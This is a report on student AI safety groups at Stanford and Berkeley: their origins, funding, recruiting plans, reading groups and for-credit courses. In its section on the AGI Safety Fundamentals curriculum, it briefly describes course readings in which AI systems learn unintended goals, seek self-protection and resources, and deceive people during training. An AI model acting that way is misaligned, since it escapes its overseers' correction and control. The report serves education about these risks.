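# Student AI safety groups, reading groups and courses at Berkeley and Stanford

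## The groups, the two universities and how they came to AI safety

Stanford AI Alignment (SAIA) and the Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students (BASIS) are student groups at Stanford University and the University of California, Berkeley. Since 2022, students in these groups have recruited other students into AI safety, taught the subject in reading groups and for-credit courses, and paired members with working researchers on projects. Similar groups exist at other universities, including Harvard and Georgia Tech, and the nonprofit Kairos now funds most of them.

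AI safety is work to prevent harm from AI systems. The student groups mostly mean severe harm from very capable systems, up to the loss of human control over them. AI alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. At Stanford the term has a broader meaning. Gabe Mukobi, who drew up SAIA's plans in 2022, used it to cover governance and strategy as well as technical research. He chose the term because Stanford already had a Center for AI Safety, and he wanted his group's name to show its concern with long-term and catastrophic risk.

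An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Concern about such risks is common in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with the time and money available and has student groups on many campuses. People in the movement use "field-building" to mean enlarging a research field by recruiting, teaching, funding and connecting people. SAIA and BASIS are field-building projects, and their organizers evaluate them as such. BASIS (2023) wrote in a report on its first research program that a primary goal of university groups is to produce "counterfactual alignment researchers", people who would not have entered the field otherwise. Mukobi proposed nearly the same measure for SAIA.

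### From a class on human extinction to Kairos

Stephen Luby, a professor of medicine who works on infectious diseases, and Paul Edwards, who directs Stanford's Program on Science, Technology & Society, taught Stanford undergraduates a course called "Preventing Human Extinction". The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) grew out of that collaboration, according to *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, a profile by Founders Pledge, which advises donors. SERI launched on 15 May 2020, according to a reference entry of the same name on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. Luby and Edwards direct it, and students take part through research fellowships, talks and discussion groups. Open Philanthropy, for years the main funder of the student groups, recommended $1.5 million to SERI for student education.

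SERI covers much more than AI. Luby Lab's *Existential Risks* lists SERI's subjects as nuclear war, pandemics, bioterrorism, catastrophic accidents and extreme climate change, and does not name AI. However, one of SERI's early discussion groups was an introductory reading group on "transformative AI safety", so some Stanford students were probably reading about the subject before SAIA existed.

In spring 2022, the organizers of Stanford Effective Altruism spun off SAIA (pronounced "sigh-uh") to work only on AI alignment. Mukobi hoped to make it a child organization of SERI, or even of the Stanford Center for AI Safety, so that it could benefit from their reputations and contacts. It is unclear whether either tie became formal.

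BASIS started its reading group in fall 2022. In spring 2023 it ran the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), in which students worked on projects under researchers from universities, nonprofits and AI companies. The Berkeley organizers took the name from SAIA's Supervised Program in Alignment Research and drew heavily on its materials, but they hoped to make theirs a central program across several universities. BASIS reported that groups running research programs alone tended to run short of mentors and organizers' time, and that a central program might fix both shortages. BASIS accepted outside applicants from the first round and planned the next round, in fall 2023, with the student groups at Stanford and Georgia Tech.

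SPAR has since left both campuses. Kairos (2026) says it was founded in mid-2024 and took over SPAR some time later. SPAR is now a three-month remote program that takes five to twenty hours a week (SPAR, *Research program for AI risks*), and Berkeley and Stanford students can apply like anyone else.

On 22 July 2025, Covarrubias and Topaz (2025) announced in *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* that Kairos would take over financial support for university AI safety groups. Open Philanthropy closed its own program for university groups the same month. It said its view of the groups' value had not changed, and that Kairos was better placed to give organizers the active support they benefit from.

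Under the new program, Pathfinder, a group receives an initial $500, then more money according to a budget that its organizers draft with a mentor. Many student groups are not legal entities, so the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that handles money and administration for university groups, holds their funds. Organizers pay for food or rooms with a card that has a spending limit, whereas Open Philanthropy used to send money to their bank accounts. Kairos expected to give groups about as much funding as before.

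SAIA and BASIS appear in neither announcement, so the handover alone does not show that Kairos funds either group. The handover also did not bring in a new source of money. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, has since committed $50 million to Kairos.

### Two calendars and two sets of rules for student teaching

Stanford teaches in ten-week quarters and Berkeley in semesters of about fifteen weeks. The length of the term determines how much reading a weekly group can fit in and how long a student who misses the start must wait for the next round. SAIA's organizers wanted to hold their introductory session in the first weeks of a quarter, before students had filled their schedules.

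Students at both universities can teach other students for credit, but the terms differ. Stanford's Faculty Senate approved student-initiated courses to give undergraduates a more active part in the curriculum. Under Stanford University's policy, *Student Initiated Courses*, only undergraduates may propose one; graduate students must approach the relevant program instead. The proposer must find a faculty sponsor with a teaching appointment in the department. The official instructor is the sponsor or an eligible substitute, such as a graduate teaching affiliate, but the sponsor is responsible for the quality of the course even if undergraduates lead every session. Departments do not have to sponsor these courses, and those that do may add their own procedures, as the Science, Technology & Society program does in *STS Student-Initiated Courses*.

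A student-initiated course carries one or two units of credit, graded "satisfactory" or no credit. It admits at most 20 students and no auditors, which limits how many people a group can reach through it. Mukobi planned for reading groups of eight, so a full course would hold about as many students as two and a half reading groups, and it would require finding a sponsor and filing a proposal three months ahead.

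Berkeley's counterpart is the DeCal, a course that students teach for credit under a faculty sponsor. DeCals are usually numbered 98 or 198, and they can make up only a small part of a degree. UC Berkeley's *Academic Policies* for 2022-23 let a student count at most 16 units from courses numbered 97 to 99 and 197 to 199 toward a bachelor's degree, and at most four in a single semester.

In spring 2023, BASIS required participants in its research program, SPAR, to enroll in its own DeCal if they had not yet studied AI safety in any depth. Berkeley participants could also earn research credits through the group's faculty advisor, the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Student groups depend on their university mainly for this kind of credit, because it requires a willing professor, while students can run a reading group with little more than a room.

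### What was running in 2025-26

BASIS's activities are better documented. For fall 2025 its leaders drafted a syllabus for an AI Safety Policy Fellowship, adapting it from the program of Harvard's student group. The opening weeks assume very little prior knowledge, and BASIS assigned part of an introductory video on neural networks before surveys of catastrophic risk. In early 2026 the group held a hackathon on US AI policy for participants from around the country. Entrants wrote policy briefs on deepfakes in elections, the effects of data centers on communities, or export controls, and submitted them online between 23 January and 1 February. BASIS then invited finalists to Berkeley for a last round that ended on 1 March.

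Evidence for the rest of its program is weaker. The EA Forum lists the group under a slightly different name, the Berkeley AI Safety Student Initiative, and an undated description there includes a DeCal and a research program among its activities. In March 2026 the listing showed no upcoming events. The last research round with a firm date is from fall 2024. BASIS's *Fall 2024 Projects* (2024) listed five projects, most requiring at least eight to ten hours a week. Both of the dated activities from 2025-26 concern policy, while the spring 2023 projects were nearly all technical. That may reflect a change of interest, or only which pages happen to be public. It is unclear what BASIS was running in fall 2026.

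Even less is certain about Stanford AI Alignment (SAIA), including which reading groups, courses or projects it ran in 2025-26 and whether it ran any in fall 2026. In June 2026 its EA Forum listing included a mission to "accelerate students into highly-impactful careers in AI safety", build a community at Stanford and do research, but no events. The lack of events is poor evidence that the group has stopped, because student groups advertise mainly on campus, through mailing lists and at other clubs. But the listing isn't evidence of a working program either.

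The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) was active in 2026, mainly as a host of academic meetings. In August its website listed a 2026 symposium on emerging technologies and existential risk, after similar conferences in each of the previous three years. The only undergraduate research fellowships in the site's menu were from the summers of 2020 and 2021. SERI seems to have moved away from the student programs it began with, although the menu is only a rough guide to its activities.

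### Faculty bodies with similar names

The Stanford Center for AI Safety is a research center in the School of Engineering, and SAIA is not part of it. Three professors direct the center, one from computer science and two from aeronautics and astronautics. It has paid staff and used its *Executive Overview* (2026) to seek companies as members. Much of its research concerns safety in the engineering sense. The graduate students listed in its *Our People* work on robot control, formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) and navigation for lunar rovers.

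The separation is not complete. Luby and Edwards, SERI's directors, are affiliated faculty of the center, and two of its graduate students list AI alignment as their subject. A Stanford student who wants to study AI safety could reasonably end up at either place, and would find quite different work at each.

Two professors, Will Fithian of statistics and Wes Holliday of philosophy, organize Berkeley AI Risk, a community of faculty and students. Its questions are close to those of Berkeley's student groups, so it is hard to tell them apart by subject. One question is how to prevent people from gradually losing power as AI systems take over more of society's roles. Another is whether humanity could decline to build autonomous general AI, as it has declined to clone humans.

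It also has a speaker series and a reading group, but it differs from BASIS in who runs the meetings and how much they expect of attendees. Fithian's (2026) *AI Interpretability* set out fifteen weeks of research papers, for graduate students, on how to study the inner workings of AI models. It began with a technical review of the field, while the BASIS fellowship began with what a neural network is.

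BERI's name resembles SERI's, but BERI is an independent nonprofit and not part of UC Berkeley. Good Ventures, a foundation that publishes grants made on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, calls BASIS "a student-run organization", although the group's grant went through UC Berkeley.

### Who wrote the record

The public record of the groups consists of organizers' plans, syllabuses, reports on the research programs, grant records and career data, and some journalism and interview research by outsiders. Organizers or funders wrote most of it, often while recruiting. The 2023 BASIS report is also an appeal for researchers to supervise the next round of projects. Kairos published its 2026 account of its own results alongside ten job openings. Mukobi wrote his plan before SAIA's first full year, and in June 2023 he added a note that the group had "diverged significantly" from some of it, so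 the plan is good evidence of his intentions but much weaker evidence of what students did.

The same authors sometimes admit their own shortcomings. The BASIS organizers reported that one person had done most of the work on SPAR and that they had started preparing only about a month before the semester. Such admissions deserve more trust than claims of success because they make their authors look worse. Figures for how many careers a program has launched need the most caution, because its own staff usually both count the careers and judge whether the program made the difference.

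## What the organizers planned and how they recruited

Gabe Mukobi's 2022 plan for SAIA, *The Tree of Life*, describes what the organizers intended to do. Mukobi wrote that organizers had tested only parts of it. These were mostly the reading groups, which had been tried at other universities, and ways of advising members and holding them to their goals, which had been tried at Stanford Effective Altruism. He called the rest "mostly educated guesses". In June 2023, he wrote that SAIA had diverged from the plan and called its first year "quite successful", but he did not say what the group had changed.

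He drew on similar plans by organizers at Georgia Tech and Harvard. Students there have since written about how such methods worked for them, and their accounts can help readers check his reasoning.

### Four stages, from an email to a job

Mukobi drew the plan as a tree, with a broad pool of students as the soil. He planned to write to school-wide email lists and clubs for AI, policy and entrepreneurship, and to ask professors for a few minutes at the start of their classes. Early in the term, students who responded would come to an introductory session of about an hour. The organizers would give or show a talk of about 20 minutes, lead a discussion, describe the range of skills the field needed and hand out a sign-up form for reading groups. Mukobi expected free food and books to keep the audience "captive" for the hour.

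The reading group would teach the subject and test whether students suited it. Mukobi expected many to discover that they did not want to work in AI safety. He did not count that as a failure, since such wide outreach was bound to bring in people poorly suited to it. But he wanted to avoid losing students because they were bored, had a busy week or felt they did not belong. Organizers would therefore group students with similar backgrounds, send reminders a day or two before each meeting, and ask everyone to write a question about the reading in a shared spreadsheet. Students who already knew the subject well could skip this stage.

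Those who finished, stayed interested and seemed promising to the organizers would become "core members". From then on SAIA would try to keep nearly everyone. Mukobi promised core members that the group would "do everything we can to get you an impactful job in AI alignment". They would meet regularly one-on-one with an organizer or someone working in the field, and attend a weekly session where members worked side by side and shared what they planned to finish. The group would also invite them to closed workshops and retreats. Mukobi wanted them to do useful work while still students, such as running experiments or researching policy.

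The last stage was a network of graduates and other professionals who would come back as mentors and guest speakers and pass on job openings. Mukobi developed this stage the least, and the organizers' work would mostly end there.

The scheme gives organizers a lot of discretion over who becomes a core member. Mukobi's only criteria were interest, promise and decent levels of altruism, responsibility and concern for safety.

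### Testing the premises

Mukobi listed his assumptions and noted that people who disagreed with them might plan differently. He assumed that AI alignment is short of talented people and that universities have many students who could do the work. He thought many of these students weren't doing it simply because nobody had introduced them to it. He considered effective altruism (EA) groups a poor way to introduce them, because the work does not require an EA outlook and some suitable students dislike EA. He thought other students already cared about the problem but lacked skills, confidence or a mentor, and that individual meetings and public commitments among peers could help them. If these assumptions hold, a group that reaches more students and supports the ones who stay will add people to the field.

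AI safety has an uneven shortage of talent. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of writing on hiring needs, describes strong pipelines for young technical researchers and a shortage of senior researchers who could mentor them. Routes into policy work are weaker. A student group that trains technical beginners therefore adds to the best-supplied part of the field, at least for the first few years.

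*Lessons from a Year of University AI Safety Field Building* reports that the Georgia Tech organizers decided to spend less time training new undergraduates, who would soon get the skills elsewhere. An organizer at the University of Chicago replied that a beginner probably needs at least three years to reach an organization that does good research, but thought training beginners was worthwhile because advanced AI was probably further off than most organizers believed. Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, said at a Stanford talk in November 2026 that technically minded students had a year to contribute at the leading AI companies, and that afterwards "it's all politics for all of us" (Grayson 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*). If he is right, a technical career plan is already too slow for a first-year student, and the governance side of SAIA's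 plan matters more.

Universities probably have suitable students, but it is hard to say how many. *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* reports that more than 15 members were placed in paid fellowships and full-time roles, from a group with 50 to 100 active members. The group's organizers also found that students finishing the introductory program generally could not yet get into the competitive research fellowships and had no obvious next step.

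Mukobi had some evidence about exposure from Stanford Effective Altruism. When the group advertised an AI speaker by email, people its organizers had never met came to its Monday dinners. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* describes a similar surprise at the University of British Columbia, where the founders had hoped to get one to three students excited about the subject. Their events drew more than 30 people on average, and more than 50 joined their programs in the first year. But attendance is weak evidence that students will change careers, and the founders concluded that "translating interest into action is hard".

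Lack of exposure is also a weaker explanation than it was in 2022 for why students don't work on AI safety. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI sponsored Coxon's talk, which warned of human extinction and drew about 200 people. A technical student at Stanford who is not working on AI safety in 2026 has probably at least heard of it.

Mukobi cited the same Monday dinners as evidence that EA groups miss suitable students. Some attendees had heard of the EA group's introductory program and decided not to apply, though he did not say how many. Organizers elsewhere still disagree about how separate their groups should be from EA.

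He seems to have been right that a lack of mentors was an obstacle, but he left the lack of paid jobs off his list. *2/3 Aussie and NZ AI Safety folk often or sometimes feel* surveyed 37 people in Australia and New Zealand who worked in AI safety or hoped to. They rated how much various obstacles had limited them, and a lack of local, well-paid jobs scored 3.11 and a lack of mentorship 3.03. The lack of local jobs is probably a smaller problem for students at Stanford and Berkeley, who live near many of the employers.

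Individual meetings have the best support among Mukobi's remedies. The Georgia Tech organizers call them "probably your most underused tool" and describe three people who became involved through dinners or conversations with organizers. One of the three is now chief of staff at METR, an AI evaluation organization. The organizers chose these cases as successes, so they show that meetings can work but not how often.

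Groups that relied on peer accountability did much worse. *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* describes groups in which students worked through a technical curriculum together, with mentoring only on request. Two of about 40 participants still work with the organization, and the organizers ended the program. They concluded that a demanding curriculum needs more contact than mentoring on request. Mukobi's plan includes more contact, which organizers have to provide.

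### What ten hours a week can support

Mukobi made "a very rough calculation" of the time his plan would take. He started with one organizer working ten hours a week and multiplied by four.

| Weekly activity | Hours per organizer | Supported by one organizer | Supported by four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two reading groups of eight | 4 | 16 readers | 64 readers |
| Five 30-minute individual meetings | 2.5 | 5 core members | 20 core members |
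| One event | 3.5 | 1 event | 4 events |
| Total | 10 | 21 students | 84 students |

On these figures, each reader takes 15 minutes of an organizer's week and each core member takes 30, not counting events. If four organizers each ran an event, the group would hold four a week, but Mukobi wanted a single weekly session at its center. Sharing one event looks like an easy way to free 10.5 hours, enough for 21 more individual meetings. Mukobi also allowed for meeting core members every two weeks or every month, so the same hours would cover two or four times as many of them.

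Four organizers could take on 64 new readers each quarter, or 192 over Stanford's three-quarter academic year, but they would have only 20 places for core members, who stay until they graduate or move on. After a quarter or two, a promising reader could join the core only if a member left, the organizers met people less often, or the group found more organizers. Organizers' time would then limit the size of the core as much as students' suitability.

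The starting numbers would fall as people dropped out. In 2025-26, Georgia Tech's technical groups ended at about 50% of their starting size and its policy groups at about 85%. At those rates, 64 readers would fall to 32 or 54, and a group of eight would fall to four or seven. The Georgia Tech organizers think five or six is the best size, so they recommend starting technical groups with 10 to 12 people and policy groups with six to eight.

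The Harvard and MIT groups had put 130 students into 13 reading groups. In a comment on their results, Mukobi suggested that having ten students per group might have contributed to the high drop-out. If he was right, Georgia Tech's remedy could make the drop-out worse.

The ten hours also exclude most of the preparation. Mukobi wrote that the critical work comes mainly before each term, and he would not have recommended the plan to a new community without an established EA group or at least four part-time organizers. At Harvard and MIT, several organizers worked mostly full-time, according to *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*. Leading 13 introductory groups takes only 26 hours a week at Mukobi's rate, so those organizers' other work must have taken far longer.

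SAIA's actual numbers were not far from the calculation. A July 2023 Washington Post article, which the Anchorage Daily News reprinted, reported that 100 students had completed SAIA's discussion groups. The group had begun its second round by then. By that calculation, four organizers could have started 128 students in two rounds. It is unclear how many organizers SAIA had or how many students dropped out.

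### A few exceptional people or many good ones

One objection to wide recruiting is that the field needs a few exceptional people rather than many good ones. Research output may be heavy-tailed, with a few people producing a large share of the total. On that view, organizers should spend their time on the rare student who might become one of those few people.

Mukobi replied that a heavy tail is a reason to recruit widely, because a larger sample is likely to include more exceptional students. Suppose one student in 200 is exceptional. A group that reaches 50 students at random has about a 22% chance of meeting at least one of them, and a group that reaches 600 has about a 95% chance.

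He acknowledged that the reply depends on some exceptional people never finding the field by themselves, which he thought especially likely outside technical research. It also depends on exceptional students answering the email about as often as other students do. They may answer less often because they have the most competing offers, and Mukobi worried about losing them to finance, technology and consulting.

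He conceded that the objection might hold for research scientists in 2022, but not for governance, operations, security, engineering or field-building. He added that the field might absorb many more people in four years, the usual length of an American undergraduate degree. Those four years have now passed. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes shortages in policy, and possibly in AI security, which fit his view that the field needed more than star researchers. The good supply of junior technical researchers fits it less well.

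Georgia Tech's organizers advise investing in a few highly motivated people beyond the introductory program "rather than casting a wide net", because almost everyone in the group who has completed a competitive fellowship, or is likely to stay in AI safety, showed an interest early on. But they also recommend running more introductory groups when there are enough good applicants, because selection is noisy. In fall 2025 they accepted about 58 of 150 technical applicants and believe they missed several great ones. Their advice is compatible with Mukobi's wide outreach but fits less well with his calculation, which gives every core member the same half hour.

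Organizers have also become more selective about whom they admit. Mukobi planned to let students join a reading group by leaving a name and email address. *AI Safety University Organizing* summarizes the views of organizers from 13 groups, including votes at a workshop that about 15 organizers attended. The attendees voted nine to two for being selective about admission to introductory programs, for example by accepting fewer than half of applicants. They also favored an application that takes at least 15 minutes, to screen out people likely to leave. But they voted nine to three against putting talent ahead of motivation.

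### Students who speed up AI, and professors who doubt the risk

A student who learns enough machine learning to work on safety can also work on capabilities, the research that makes AI systems more powerful. If more powerful systems are dangerous, a student group could do harm by training people who go on to build them. Mukobi hoped to limit this risk by choosing safety-minded students for further training after the reading group, and by discussing the risks of particular jobs in individual meetings.

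Mukobi also argued that the plan would be worthwhile even if these precautions failed. He considered a pessimistic case in which a group produced as many capabilities researchers as safety researchers. He thought the group would still do good on balance, because one more safety researcher would do much more good than one more capabilities researcher would do harm. Many people already worked on capabilities, and only a small fraction of their research was likely to bring advanced AI sooner. Few people worked on alignment, and much of the easier work was still undone.

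This argument is in tension with his reply about exceptional people. One more average capabilities researcher may well make little difference, but Mukobi wanted wide outreach because it would find exceptional students, and one of them could do much more harm by going into capabilities research. The precautions also don't cover students who leave after the reading group. They have heard that AI could transform the world within their lifetimes, but they get no job advice from SAIA.

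It can be hard to say whether a job counts as a benefit or a harm. Georgia Tech's organizers count a fellowship at Anthropic and a place on Meta's alignment team among their successes. Coxon left Anthropic over the risks of its work and told the Stanford audience that the leading companies give only "lip service" to slowing down. Someone who agrees with him might doubt that such placements reduce the danger.

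Mukobi also thought the group could harm its reputation by recruiting publicly among people who believed AI alignment was not worth working on. He decided to focus on students first and, until SAIA was better established, to avoid targeted outreach to "unaligned AI professors", apart from asking to speak briefly in their classes. *Analysis of AI Safety Surveys for Field-Building Insights* gives some support for expecting younger people to be more receptive. It reports that academics with less experience are more sympathetic to concerns about AI safety and existential risk, though some of the samples were small.

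Later organizers mostly regret doing so little with professors. *AI Safety University Organizing* says with high confidence that most large groups do too little outreach to faculty. A founder of the University of Buenos Aires group commented that a professor had sent recruiting emails for the group and vouched for it. At Georgia Tech, organizers met individually with about eight new professors in 2025-26 and gained new research projects, a free conference room and verbal commitments from at least six faculty members to contribute to a research center. In a Georgia Tech article, Tom Conte, the associate dean for research in the College of Computing, credits the group with putting the university "at the forefront" of the debate about responsible AI.

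These professors may have been friendlier than the ones Mukobi wanted to avoid, and AI safety had by then become a much more familiar subject. His caution may have been reasonable in 2022. He had particular reason to be cautious at Stanford. He told the Washington Post that it lagged behind Berkeley, where younger faculty did alignment research.

### Emails, food and the club season

SAIA's recruiting in 2022-23 followed the first stage of the plan fairly closely. In September 2022 Mukobi emailed Stanford's student lists about a student-led, for-credit seminar on AI safety. According to the article in the Anchorage Daily News, he wrote that AI systems sharing human values could bring "an amazing world free from diseases, poverty, and suffering", while failure could mean "human extinction or our permanent disempowerment". He did not mention effective altruism. The introductory session would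 last 30 minutes, half the length he had planned, and anyone who came would get free boba tea.

Writing in September fit his own advice. Replying to a reader of the plan under the name GabeM, he recommended contacting students early in the term, "when students still read their emails". He expected to meet some students too late, in the middle of a quarter. SAIA would offer them a place the next term and, in the meantime, individual meetings, readings and invitations to meet guest speakers. He thought the wait might delay their careers, but only slightly compared with the time needed for courses and research. The MIT organizers later suspected that starting too late in the semester had contributed to their poor retention.

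Besides drinks, SAIA gave away books, including *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI. The group stopped offering it after a racist message Bostrom had written decades earlier surfaced in January 2023.

That spring, Mukobi used the news to recruit. In March the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio signed an open letter calling on the industry to pause, and Mukobi wrote to the student lists again to warn that rapid advances in AI were outpacing safety. He wrote that "everyone" was "starting to notice some of the consequences", and linked each word to a different article, post or video about the danger. The email probably reached a more receptive audience than his first. In May, after Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI, Mukobi heard students discussing AI safety in the halls of the computer science building.

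Other groups have kept the same basic methods. The organizers in *AI Safety University Organizing* considered mailing lists highly effective and thought good food helped keep students coming. The Virginia AI Security Initiative, a group at the University of Virginia, offered dinner at an interest meeting on 26 August 2026 and took applications until 6 September.

Organizers agree less about how alarming an invitation should be. They voted 9 to 0.5 that advertising should explicitly mention catastrophic risk (several tallies include fractional votes). But they voted 8 to 3.5 against the claim that groups should be "as truthful as possible in your outreach, including being ~doomy". The claim combines honesty with gloom, so most of them may have objected only to a frightening tone. Mukobi's September email mentioned extinction but also the hope of a world without disease. In its EA Forum listing,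 the Berkeley AI Safety Student Initiative describes students interested in "robust, interpretable, and safe machine learning systems" and does not mention catastrophe.

At Berkeley, BASIS had to recruit among clubs that choose their members much as employers do. Berkeley's Model United Nations club takes about 20% of roughly 100 applicants each semester, after three rounds of interviews, according to *College clubs becoming just as competitive as getting into college*, an article by EdSource student reporters that ran in Piedmont Exedra. *Navigating Club Culture*, AWE Berkeley's guide for students, warns of clubs that get more than 100 applications for fewer than ten places.

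BASIS advertised its first research program to Berkeley students in the first week of the spring 2023 semester. Applications were due on 25 January, a typical deadline for the university's technical clubs, so students had about a week to apply. The timing let BASIS reach students while they were choosing clubs, but it also meant that the program competed directly with those clubs. The organizers had started preparing too late to advertise much. At another computer science club's social event, one of them met students who thought the program sounded interesting but had not considered applying, because they had already committed their time elsewhere.

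## Reading groups and courses for credit

A student who joined a SAIA reading group in fall 2022 probably read AGI Safety Fundamentals, a curriculum that student groups at several universities had already used. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do about as wide a range of tasks as a person can. Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI, chose the readings, and EA Cambridge, an effective altruism group in Cambridge, England, ran an online course based on them. In late 2021, the group's *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application* reported that the latest cohort had about 150 participants and 25 facilitators around the world.

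Mukobi planned to default to Ngo's technical curriculum, which Stanford Effective Altruism had run that spring. He planned to use a matching governance curriculum for students who seemed better suited to policy. He also considered writing a new curriculum for students who wanted to run experiments on machine learning models.

### How a weekly session works

In the online course, participants join groups of four to six people with similar knowledge of machine learning and AI safety. Before each meeting they do the core readings and one exercise of their choice. A 2022 version of Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* allows about two hours for this. The group then meets for an hour and a half with a facilitator, who can draw on a list of questions. Ngo expected most people to find parts of the readings confusing and wanted the discussion to clear them up. EA Cambridge paid each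 facilitator $1,000 for two to three hours a week over eight weeks, or roughly $40 to $60 an hour.

The exercises require students to do more than summarize the reading. In one, they describe how a language model such as GPT-3 might learn a goal that leads to bad behavior in unfamiliar situations, and how they would test whether that had happened.

Ngo devoted the first three weeks to the argument that AGI could be catastrophic. The first week covers what AGI is and when it might arrive. Students read a 2021 summary of a forecast that within four decades it would probably be feasible to train neural networks the size of a human brain to do highly consequential work.

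The second week is about why an AI system might pursue goals that nobody intended. Developers train many systems with a reward function, a formula that scores the system's behavior, which may fail to capture what they want. Even with a good formula, the system may learn some other goal that happened to earn high scores during training. The readings then argue that almost any goal would give a very capable system reasons to protect itself and gather resources. The third week covers how such systems could cause a catastrophe, for example by deceiving people during training.

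The course then turns to possible solutions. Weeks four and five cover ways to train AI systems with human feedback, and week six covers interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. In 2021 the seventh week covered only governance. In 2022 it also covered mathematical theories of AI agents and careers in alignment, which left less time for policy. The careers material suited groups like SAIA, which used the course to find people who might work in the field.

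The choice of core readings can settle a question before the group discusses it. When Ngo posted the 2021 curriculum, a former participant pointed out that the required readings for week two now assumed that AGI would have large-scale goals. The participant had once assumed this too, but had learned from an essay by Ngo in an earlier round that it was not logically necessary. Ngo agreed that the question was important and swapped in part of a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that discusses it. By the 2022 version, Carlsmith's report had moved to the optional readings, but the curriculum still had a discussion question on when it is useful to describe a chess program as having the goal of winning.

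Other questions also invite disagreement, including one about the most plausible ways the prediction of transformative AGI could turn out to be false. But no core reading in the first three weeks makes the case against the risk, so the group has to come up with the objections itself. That's a lot to ask of beginners, so the facilitator's knowledge is important.

Ngo did not design the course around an American university term. A Stanford group that started in the second week of the quarter would hold its seventh discussion in week eight. The course then allows four weeks for individual projects, so students would present them in week 12, after the ten-week quarter had ended. Berkeley's semester is long enough for both the discussions and the projects.

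Some groups also require less time from students. A Princeton group's *Intro Seminars* describes an eight-week program, also offered at Stanford and Berkeley, in which participants alternate between reading and discussion during a single two-hour meeting each week. Ngo's format takes about three and a half hours a week. Nobody arrives unprepared when the reading is done in the meeting, but there is much less time for difficult papers.

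### SAIA's groups and the books it gave away

The Anchorage Daily News article's figure of 100 students by mid-2023 combines SAIA's introductory and intermediate groups, so it doesn't show how many students went beyond the introductory level. It also doesn't show how many meetings a student had to attend to be counted as completing a group.

It is also unclear what the intermediate groups read. One possibility is the *Alignment 201 curriculum*, a follow-up to Ngo's that aims to help readers understand current research discussions. It assumes that they have taken courses in deep learning and reinforcement learning or have equivalent knowledge. It also advises most people who want to work on alignment to get much more machine learning experience before reading all of it. If SAIA used it, few students could have gone straight from the introductory group to the intermediate one.

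SAIA's seminar for credit probably accounted for a minority of the 100. If the organizers ran it as a student-initiated course, it could admit at most 20 students each time, or 40 over two quarters. The others would have attended without credit. Credit gives students a reason to keep coming when they get busy, but the available records don't show whether students finished the seminar more often than the ordinary groups.

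SAIA stopped giving away *Superintelligence* because its author, Nick Bostrom, had written a racist message that used a slur and said Black people were less intelligent than white people. He apologized for the slur but for little else. Mukobi, who identifies as biracial, called the message "sus" and considered it Bostrom's failure rather than the movement's.

The reading groups may still have read Bostrom after the giveaway ended. Ngo's 2022 curriculum includes a chapter of *Superintelligence* in the core readings for week two. The chapter argues that almost any goal would lead an AI system to seek power. It is unclear whether SAIA dropped the chapter or replaced it with another text that makes the same argument.

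### The DeCal and policy fellowship at Berkeley

The largest gap in the record of student teaching is the DeCal run by the Berkeley AI Safety Student Initiative (BASIS). The group mentions the course in its listing but does not describe it, and required newcomers to its research program to take it in spring 2023. It is unclear what students read, how many units they earned or which professor sponsored the course. The sponsor may have been Stuart Russell, the group's faculty advisor, but the research credit he offered was a separate arrangement.

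BASIS planned an AI Safety Policy Fellowship for fall 2025. The first meeting, called "week zero", required no preparation, though the organizers listed two 2025 articles on what AI safety is and how it differs from AI security.

In week one, students had just under an hour of material. It included the opening of a video on neural networks, articles on recent progress in deep learning and on what AI means for national security, and a 2023 article that used four charts to argue that AI progress was unlikely to slow down.

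Week two covered severe risks. BASIS assigned excerpts from a survey of catastrophic AI risks by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, and part of a paper on harms from systems that act with less and less human direction. The organizers estimated that these excerpts would take 32 minutes to read. They also listed a paper by Ngo and colleagues on the alignment problem and an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, without choosing pages or estimating the time. Reading both in full would have taken much longer than week one's reading, so BASIS probably expected students to read selectively.

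The four items for week one match those in an earlier syllabus from AISST, Harvard's student group, including the estimated reading times. BASIS gave the week a new title and added the meeting before it. Borrowing a syllabus saves organizers a lot of work, and AISST had presumably tried the readings with its own students. But the syllabus was becoming dated. Students in fall 2025 read a 2023 prediction about the pace of AI progress, although two more years of results were available to test it.

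### A class on human extinction

Stanford professors were teaching undergraduates about the dangers of advanced AI before either student group existed. Stephen Luby proposed a class on human extinction to Paul Edwards in summer 2017, and they first taught it in spring 2019, according to The Stanford Daily's *THINK 65 examines paths to human extinction* (2020).

*Preventing Human Extinction* (Edwards and Luby, 2020) describes the version they taught over Zoom during the first spring of the pandemic. The four-unit course had two lectures and two discussion meetings a week. Five teaching fellows led seven discussion sections, so the class was probably much larger than the 20 students allowed in a student-initiated course.

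In the first six weeks, AI received two lectures, the same number as pandemics, nuclear war and environmental destruction. Luby gave both. The first began with the dangers of narrow AI (systems built for particular tasks) and also covered whether an AI system can have goals. Students read articles about autonomous weapons and China's ambitions in AI. For the second, on superintelligence, they read parts of *Life 3.0*, a popular book by the physicist Max Tegmark, including its fictional story about a team that builds a very powerful AI. The readings for the two lectures included no technical papers on AI alignment.

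Between the two, Luby lectured on why people do not take extinction scenarios more seriously. He discussed mental habits such as optimism and a preference for the short term. These habits may well explain why people neglect nuclear war, which everyone agrees is possible. They explain doubts about superintelligence less well, since someone might also doubt that risk because they find the arguments for it weak.

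Written work made up 60% of the grade, participation in discussion sections 30% and lecture attendance 10%. For the written work, students worked on one project throughout the term, first an annotated bibliography and then an essay about how a threat might lead to extinction and what stood in the way of preventing it. One student's project was about nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and another's was about a misaligned AI system.

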